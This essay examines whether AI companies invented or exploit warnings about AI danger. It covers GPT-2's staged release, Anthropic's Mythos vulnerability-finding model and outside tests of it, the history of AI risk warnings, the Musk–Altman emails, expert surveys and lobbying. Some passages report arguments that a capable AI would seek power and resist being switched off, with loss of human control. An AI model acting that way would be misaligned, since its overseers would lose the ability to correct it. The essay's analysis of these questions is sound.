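OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could write a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam. It published a version 8% of the size instead.

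The announcement was more modest than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that only about half its samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects. It called withholding the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Three of its seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. A critic could see the post as the origin of a sales technique, but one would also expect such a post from people who held the same worry for seven years.

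In May, OpenAI switched to what it called staged release. It published larger versions at intervals and let selected partners study the biggest ones in the meantime. It released a model about a quarter of the full size that month, a half-size model in August, and the full model in November.

By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of its partners, had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the half-sized version. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, but judged it not accurate enough to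 rely on alone.

Nobody found much misuse, probably because GPT-2 was not yet good enough to be worth a spammer's trouble. The restriction probably does not explain it, since *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model.

Researchers disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could not continue safely unless developers considered how people might misuse their models. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that the decision had "catapulted" OpenAI into the public eye and that some researchers dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, said that withholding it mostly slowed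 work on countermeasures, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had done its own staged release, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Etzioni's judgement has held up well. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses a 2024 essay in which Clark looked back on the decision. Clark borrowed a lesson from financial trading, that someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Fake articles and automated spam did become common, but people made them with later, better models.

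### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for tight security. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It wanted defenders to repair important software before other developers built similar models.

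Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the danger came from general improvements in the model, not from special training in hacking. In this case buyers were right to infer usefulness from danger, as Serazio expects them to, because a criminal and a bank would both want a tool that finds security flaws in the bank's software.

Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, joined Anthropic as launch partners, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

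Later that month Sam Altman, who had issued grave warnings himself, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the *Core Memory* podcast. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his parody of Anthropic's pitch: "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head." In the parody, Anthropic then offers to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to customers it chooses. Altman granted that some safety concerns were real, but said that certain people had long wanted to keep AI in a few hands and that fear was probably the best way to justify it.

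Altman's joke got the direction of the $100 million wrong, since Anthropic was giving away that much usage. But giving away credits and later charging a high price is also a familiar way to win customers. On 7 May, OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that the model was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). Either OpenAI had copied the marketing Altman mocked, or it had run into the same danger, or both.

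Anthropic widened access on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. But that month the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Fable line is the version with safeguards that Anthropic developed for wider release, so either the safeguards were developed very quickly or Anthropic accepted weaker ones than its wording had implied.

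The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access that security teams could apply for. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying system, but safeguards block or limit what Fable does in risky areas. The public can therefore use Anthropic's best model, but only with those safeguards.

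### Doubts and outside tests

The most quoted sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that a great deal of other software relies on. He signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview, but after waiting weeks he had to settle for someone else running the scan. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, stressed that the result was one vulnerability, "as in singular one", and concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

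Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, became more doubtful as the weeks passed. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) called the total "an extraordinary number". By June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was calling the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and he objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust figures whose details it refused to release. Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs said in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had a reputation for exaggerating what its models could do. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But withholding them would also hide an inflated claim, so tests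 by outsiders are better evidence than Anthropic's own totals.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that it solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzles at that level. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no other model had done. These networks had no active defenders,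 and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and found that people were arguing about two different skills: finding flaws and working out how to exploit known ones. On exploiting flaws, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Some comparisons that had shown the two models level used an early version of Mythos, or tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

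It is less clear whether Mythos is much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out a large amount of credits for this kind of search, and more searching would find more flaws even if Mythos were no better than earlier tools. Epoch AI also notes that curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and that its maintainers had already run several other AI tools on it. Stenberg's result is therefore good evidence that earlier tools were already strong, but weak evidence about what Mythos would find in ordinary software.

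Software makers were mostly impressed. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser after using an early version of Mythos, compared with 22 in an earlier release after using Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla's caveat that an elite human researcher could have found any of them. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. These firms were Anthropic's partners, but a company has little to gain by exaggerating the number of flaws in its own products.

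The weakest part of Anthropic's case is its claim about how serious the flaws are. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May covers checks of 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated as serious. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as serious. Months later, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had called 91.5% of them serious, and the maintainers 51.3%.

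Garrity also found that the ledger listed only 202 findings as fixed, out of a claimed total of 26,153, while Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421. He doubted the company's rate of true findings partly because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate reports (247) than fixes. That comparison is a little unfair, because withdrawing a report is quicker than writing a patch and 2,096 findings were still with maintainers. Anthropic says some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked it to slow down. The low number of fixes probably has more to do with how few people maintain open-source software than with whether the flaws exist. The mismatched totals are harder to excuse in a project that depends heavily on trust. Garrity still calls such AI tools "incredibly valuable".

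### What the restrictions cost and earned

OpenAI lost almost no sales by withholding GPT-2, because it had no product to sell in 2019. It lost some goodwill among researchers who believed in open publication, but it gained fame and perhaps job applicants. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, between two stages of the release, though a model that wrote so well might have impressed an investor without any talk of danger.

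Anthropic gave up more by keeping its best model from ordinary customers for at least two months, in a market where rivals catch up quickly. But the loss may have been smaller than it looks, because few everyday customers might have bought such an expensive model. The security firm XBOW praised Mythos Preview's precision but, according to The Decoder, thought that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. The $100 million in credits was also valued at list price, and the credits cost Anthropic less than that to provide.

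In return, Anthropic got customers eager for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for it. Anthropic also used the attention to promote a new product for business customers in its May update. The product, Claude Security, runs on models anyone can buy. If the company was counting on scarcity to keep Mythos expensive, the effect did not last, because Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did.

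Some of the attention was unwelcome. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* observed that Mythos seemed to have made the Trump administration rethink its stance on regulating AI. In June, Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI released an update that scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on one security test. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why the government had treated the two companies differently, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's warnings led to the controls. But a company that describes its model as a matter of national security gives officials a reason to restrict it.

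| Claim | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Weak: the danger was premature, but OpenAI published its own doubts | Contradicted: outside testers confirmed much of the danger |
| Coordination | No sign of it | Weak: large AI promoters joined the project, but openly, and Altman attacked it |
| Exploitation | Possible: fame and recruits, but nothing to sell | Partly supported: Anthropic used the alarm to promote products |
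| Side-effect | Supported for attention, unknown for sales | Strongly supported: organisations lobbied to get in |

The coordination entry for Mythos needs a closer look because launch partners Nvidia and Google sell AI, and Google and another partner, Amazon, had invested in Anthropic. But they joined a public project to repair their own software, which they had reason to do whatever they thought of Anthropic's publicity. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was still playing down the danger that September.

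The test results also don't show anyone's motives. OpenAI's 2019 warning looks fairly sincere, since the company had little to sell and was frank about its uncertainty, yet GPT-2 did almost no known harm. Much of Anthropic's 2026 warning turned out to be accurate, even though the company had a great deal to sell. The AI Security Institute's scores and Stenberg's disappointing result of a single vulnerability would be the same whether Anthropic restricted Mythos for money or out of conscience. A firm deciding how fast to patch its software can go by the tests alone. Anthropic's habit of overrating the seriousness of its findings is a reason for some caution about warnings that outsiders cannot test yet.

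## Where the warnings came from and what insiders believe

Dates and private papers are better evidence of motive than tests of a model, and they bear most directly on the invention claim.

### Sixty years of warnings with nothing to sell

People were warning about AI decades before DeepMind, the oldest of the companies that set out to build human-level AI, opened in 2010. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), described the problem more precisely in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine too fast to interrupt "had better be quite sure" that it is the purpose they really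 want. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. He argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the same paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was not selling AI, yet he combined the promise and the warning much as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* that by 1998 Good thought "survival" in that opening claim should probably be "extinction".

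Research groups followed in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research project AI Impacts, recalls this period in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why worrying about AI was a good use of a life. The next year she spent a few months with people who shared his worry, argued with them a lot, and counted about twenty of them in the area south of San Francisco.

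By 2014 Grace was studying how the physicist Leó Szilárd had tried to deal early with the dangers of nuclear weapons. Most of her colleagues thought the risks from AI were at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether that made their work futile. People inventing a danger to sell a product would be unlikely to say it was that far away.

Grace is defending her own community, but other records support her chronology. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. On average, respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a very capable machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that people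 might get only one chance to give it the right goal.

### How the warnings helped to start the companies

The people who warned about AI and the people who built it knew each other from the start. Yudkowsky originally wanted to bring superintelligence about as fast as possible, and he turned to its dangers when he concluded that greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. His institute helped to organise the Singularity Summit, a conference where both enthusiasts and worriers spoke. DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went there in 2010 to look for money and met Peter Thiel, who was already giving to Yudkowsky's institute and became an early investor in DeepMind. In 2011 Legg wrote on the forum LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

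The pattern continued with OpenAI. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico brought safety researchers together with Elon Musk and DeepMind's founders. A month later Altman recommended Bostrom's book in a blog post on machine intelligence. In 2023 he wrote on X that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

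Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they told Altman and Musk beforehand that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Before Amodei joined OpenAI, they also advised him against scaling models up. Amodei went ahead, and in 2021 he and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they thought Altman took the risk of catastrophe too lightly. Musk expressed a similar view in July 2026, when he told the editor of *The Economist* that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he wanted to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

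To a large extent, the warnings came before the companies and helped to create them. This refutes the invention claim in its plain form. It also gives the side-effect claim its best historical support, because alarm drew founders, researchers and money into AI years before there was a chatbot to advertise. But it drew in people who believed the warnings, not customers who took danger as a sign of quality. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attribute the overlap to a shared creed, but Yudkowsky's advice shows how sharply people with the same background could disagree about what to do.

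### What the founders wrote to one another

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case reached a jury in Oakland in April 2026. The jury did not rule on the merits because it found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge had made clear that she did not want a debate about AI risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the lawsuit made many private emails public.

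Each side released material that helped its case. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, so he had a reason to show that he had been afraid of AI. OpenAI was trying to show that he had wanted control. Neither side was trying to prove that Greg Brockman or Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, feared extinction, so the two men's passing remarks about it are more useful as evidence.

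The correspondence begins in May 2015, when Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Field (2026), in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, lists what came next. In October, Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous. In November, Musk promised his time, even if that hurt SpaceX and Tesla somewhat. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be "the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief".

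In the same exchange, Musk and Altman discussed what to call the laboratory. Musk liked a name connected with Turing as long as it didn't sound "too ominous", and he wanted to avoid any suggestion of replacing humans. They were discussing an existential threat in private while trying to sound reassuring in public, which is the reverse of what a company inventing a danger for publicity would have done.

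Fear soon mixed with financial motives. In February 2016, Brockman asked how much to offer recruits, and Musk told him to go higher because DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and would be "really bad news" if it won. In September 2017, while fighting over control of a for-profit OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that his terms could make him the dictator. They admitted in the same email that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. OpenAI (2024) published that exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, along with its claim that Musk had said he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

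Brockman was blunter in his personal notes from those weeks. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him asking, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Two months later he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions". The notes that became public contain little about extinction, but the judge quoted them because they bore on a broken promise to a charity, so she may have left out any passages about extinction.

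An email Brockman sent to Musk in January 2018 shows both motives. Under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", he wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed elsewhere, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also wanted the world to see OpenAI as a provider of public good, and he reported that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The email as a whole suggests that Brockman thought the danger was real and had noticed that taking it seriously was good for business, though parts of it could be quoted to support a purely cynical or purely admiring view of him.

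Musk sounded much the same in private as in public. When Altman complained in February 2023 that Musk's attacks hurt, Musk texted back an apology and added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Musk incorporated xAI the following month. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk said at the trial that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for preferring people to digital life. The physicist Max Tegmark had already described the insult in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so Musk did not invent it for the jury. Yet fear did not make Musk careful, and an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

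The evidence about Altman is the hardest to interpret. His early emails went to a very rich man who already feared AI, so they were also a pitch to a donor. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati now runs a competing company, but she was under oath. Someone who fears superintelligence might still think a particular model safe enough to rush, but the episode reflects badly on the "second key".

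Private notes also count against the coordination claim. Amodei wrote in his that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026. When the magazine asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply should alarm anyone worried about OpenAI's safety work, but a company that used fear of extinction to sell its products would have had someone available to discuss it.

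### Resignations and what they cost

Coxon left too recently for anyone to know what he will gain or lose by it, but more is known about the effects of earlier departures. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, and told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. Leaving cost him little money, since he was old enough to retire and had sold his start-up to Google for $44 million a decade earlier. But few scientists with his reputation question the value of the work that earned it, and he had no rival product to promote.

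Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He kept them because OpenAI abandoned the threat after journalists exposed it, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused. *AI 2027*, on which he was lead author, later made him well known. Risking the shares for fame, as a sceptic could say he did, would have been reckless for someone who thought the danger was imaginary, because almost nobody outside the field had heard of him at the time.

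Other people benefited from leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike resigned the month after Kokotajlo, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever left at about the same time and had raised $1 billion for a new company, Safe Superintelligence, before autumn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired that April, published a long essay predicting superintelligence within the decade and started an investment fund that bets on the AI boom. Amodei's departure was the most profitable, since it led to the founding of Anthropic.

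Leaving over safety is therefore a costly signal only if the person expected, at the time, to lose something by it. Sutskever may have made a more convincing sacrifice when he joined OpenAI than when he left. He turned down $6 million a year at Google to join, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. OpenAI's tax filing shows that it paid him about $1.9 million in 2016, so he gave up some $4 million a year to work for a charity that he had no reason to think would make him rich.

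Resignations are also a biased sample, because people who feel fine about their employer don't publish letters about it when they leave. Evidence about the workers who stayed comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him out. A pending deal would have let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the investor made it clear that the deal depended on his return. Even Sutskever, who had led the effort to remove him, signed the employees' letter asking for him back. The board hadn't named safety as its reason, so signing didn't mean dismissing the danger, and employees could sincerely fear the technology while still protecting their shares in it.

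### What AI researchers think

Most AI researchers do not run companies or publicly resign from them, and surveys have recorded their views for more than a decade.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome they judged | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 experts invited (31%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level machines, meaning existential catastrophe | Mean 18% |
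| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences (21%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 participants (about 15% of those invited took part) | AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, different wording | 661 of the same participants | The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |

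The 2016 survey came out before OpenAI had anything to sell. When Grace's team repeated its question in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and frightening statements by executives that spring, the median was still 5%. If those statements were a campaign, they don't seem to have changed the typical expert's estimate. Many respondents were worried, though. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that, depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

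The exact figures deserve much less trust. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. People with a firm estimate would not have been so sensitive to the wording. Also, about 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part. If most of them thought the chance was close to zero, the true median would be far below 5%.

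Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, people attending conferences on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while a group drawn from the most-cited AI researchers gave it 8%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the 2023 question to the audience at a Harvard debate about AI risk. Before the debate, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had slightly altered the question, so the comparison is better evidence of self-selection than of how dangerous AI is.

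*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, questioned 111 experts and found two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people might be unable to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Their unfamiliarity may explain why they worry less, or people who already find the subject alarming may be the ones who read about it.

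All of these surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and researchers' views may have shifted a good deal since. The surveys are still evidence against the accusation that only people selling AI talk this way, because many of the respondents were academics with no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI. A sceptic may fairly reply that anyone who studies AI has some interest in it seeming important.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the worried minority from the outside, examining its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. The paper describes a community in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might read the arguments on a forum, get career advice from people who accept them, win a prize for developing them and then take a job that depends on them, often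 with money from the same few donors. Members have moved into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and have taken their ideas with them.

None of this implies bad faith. Any new field grows in roughly this way, and people who organise their careers around a belief probably hold it. But their agreement is weaker evidence that the belief is right, because a hundred people who learned the same argument from one another can all be sincere and still provide little more evidence than one person would. Surveys of the wider profession are a partial check, and they also found a good deal of worry, though at much lower probabilities than many insiders give.

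### An old fear can still be useful

One reader of worldspiritsockpuppet accepted Grace's history and agreed that nobody had invented AI risk for hype, but wrote of whether anyone was using it for hype, "I can't immediately say no!" Another commenter argued that the subject suits chief executives unusually well because talking about it doesn't sound self-serving, yet implies that AI will be worth the investment. The commenter added that most of them would avoid such talk if it were purely bad for business, but conceded that people who expect AI to matter enormously are also the most likely to found AI companies, so these companies would have worried executives even without any strategy.

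The emails show at least one deliberate use of the warnings, for recruitment. In December 2015 Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of OpenAI's opening announcement was to attract top talent. A month later, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as AI grew more dangerous, but that sharing everything was the right policy for now "for recruitment purposes". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman for their *New Yorker* investigation. Marantz told WNYC Studios that the researchers best able to build advanced AI were among the most frightened of it, so Altman had to tell them "I'm as scared as you are". OpenAI could not match Google's salaries, but it could offer these researchers the chance to be the good guys.

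Many of Farrow and Marantz's sources also said that Altman told different groups conflicting things, so that each believed he shared its concerns. This fits the exploitation claim better than the timing of his essays does. It also suggests that doom warnings won over engineers and early donors, whereas Merchant and Serazio focus mainly on buyers and investors. Altman was more restrained with lawmakers. Testifying before Congress in May 2023, he said that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the dangers he listed were privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction.

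## Lobbying, election spending and the funding of safety groups

Since 2024, people who warn about AI and people who promote it have repeatedly spent money to defeat each other's bills and candidates, which they would have little reason to do if they were running one campaign. But the two groups also share donors, former colleagues and a few public commitments, so some critics still see them as a single industry.

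### Who wanted which law

The first big American fight over AI safety law was about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them after a catastrophe. According to the Obsolete Newsletter, Google, OpenAI and Meta "all came out hard against" the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill; the Center had collected Sam Altman's signature on the extinction statement about fifteen months earlier. Elon Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered his own company.

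New York's RAISE Act, which was softened before it became law in December 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The industry's larger aim has been federal pre-emption, meaning a national law or ban that overrides state laws. A dagger in the table marks a position that is hard to reconcile with a company's own warnings.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Requests and commitments in Washington, 2026 |
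|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed † | Asked to comply through federal or European commitments instead; accepted it once passed | Accepted the softened version | Wanted relief from state laws † | Thresholds that limit how far superintelligence may exceed people |
| Anthropic | Asked for a weaker bill, then judged its benefits likely to outweigh its costs | Supported | Criticised the early text, welcomed the final one | Opposed | Audits, and waiting periods for AI that improves itself |
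| Google | Opposed † | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | Lobbied for it † | Endorsed a slower pace; signed the White House accord |
| Meta | Opposed | Opposed through trade groups, later called it a positive step | Opposed through trade groups | Lobbied for it | Signed the White House accord |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Supported | One light national rulebook |
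| Safety groups such as Encode | Sponsored | Sponsored | Supported | Opposed | Proposals from compulsory testing to a ban on superintelligence |

A company can fear human extinction and still think a particular state bill is bad. OpenAI argued in 2024 that Congress should handle the matter, but it did not go on to press Congress for strict rules, which weakens that defence. In May 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Similarly, Google's DeepMind laboratory published a paper in April 2025 on harms from AI that could "permanently destroy humanity", and by June Google's lobbyists were urging the Senate to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years.

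Some leaders warn about AI in general terms but oppose specific bills. This is some of the better evidence for the exploitation claim, because such a leader gets credit for candour without accepting the limits the bill would impose. Not everyone fits this pattern. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz played down the danger and opposed the laws, which is a consistent position. Anthropic warned of the danger and mostly supported the laws, but it first persuaded California's legislators to remove some of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Its opposition to the ten-year ban also hurt it politically. Dario Amodei called the ban "too blunt", and Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* noted that he was missing from White House events while other technology leaders were scrambling to win the administration's favour.

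According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three more recent proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Schiff's bill would require approval before release, which Altman asked for in 2023 and rejected in 2025. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so none meets the main demand of the companies that want pre-emption. None had become law by early December. How each company lobbies on the final texts will be better evidence of its position than its essays are.

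OpenAI has also treated safety groups as opponents in court. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, it subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. It suspected that Musk, a rival, was behind them, which was in effect a coordination claim of its own. One subpoena, which a sheriff's deputy delivered to the home of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, demanded his private messages about SB 53. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

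### The fight over Alex Bores

Companies and their owners took the same dispute into the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that a newer committee, Innovation Council Action, has the same aim.

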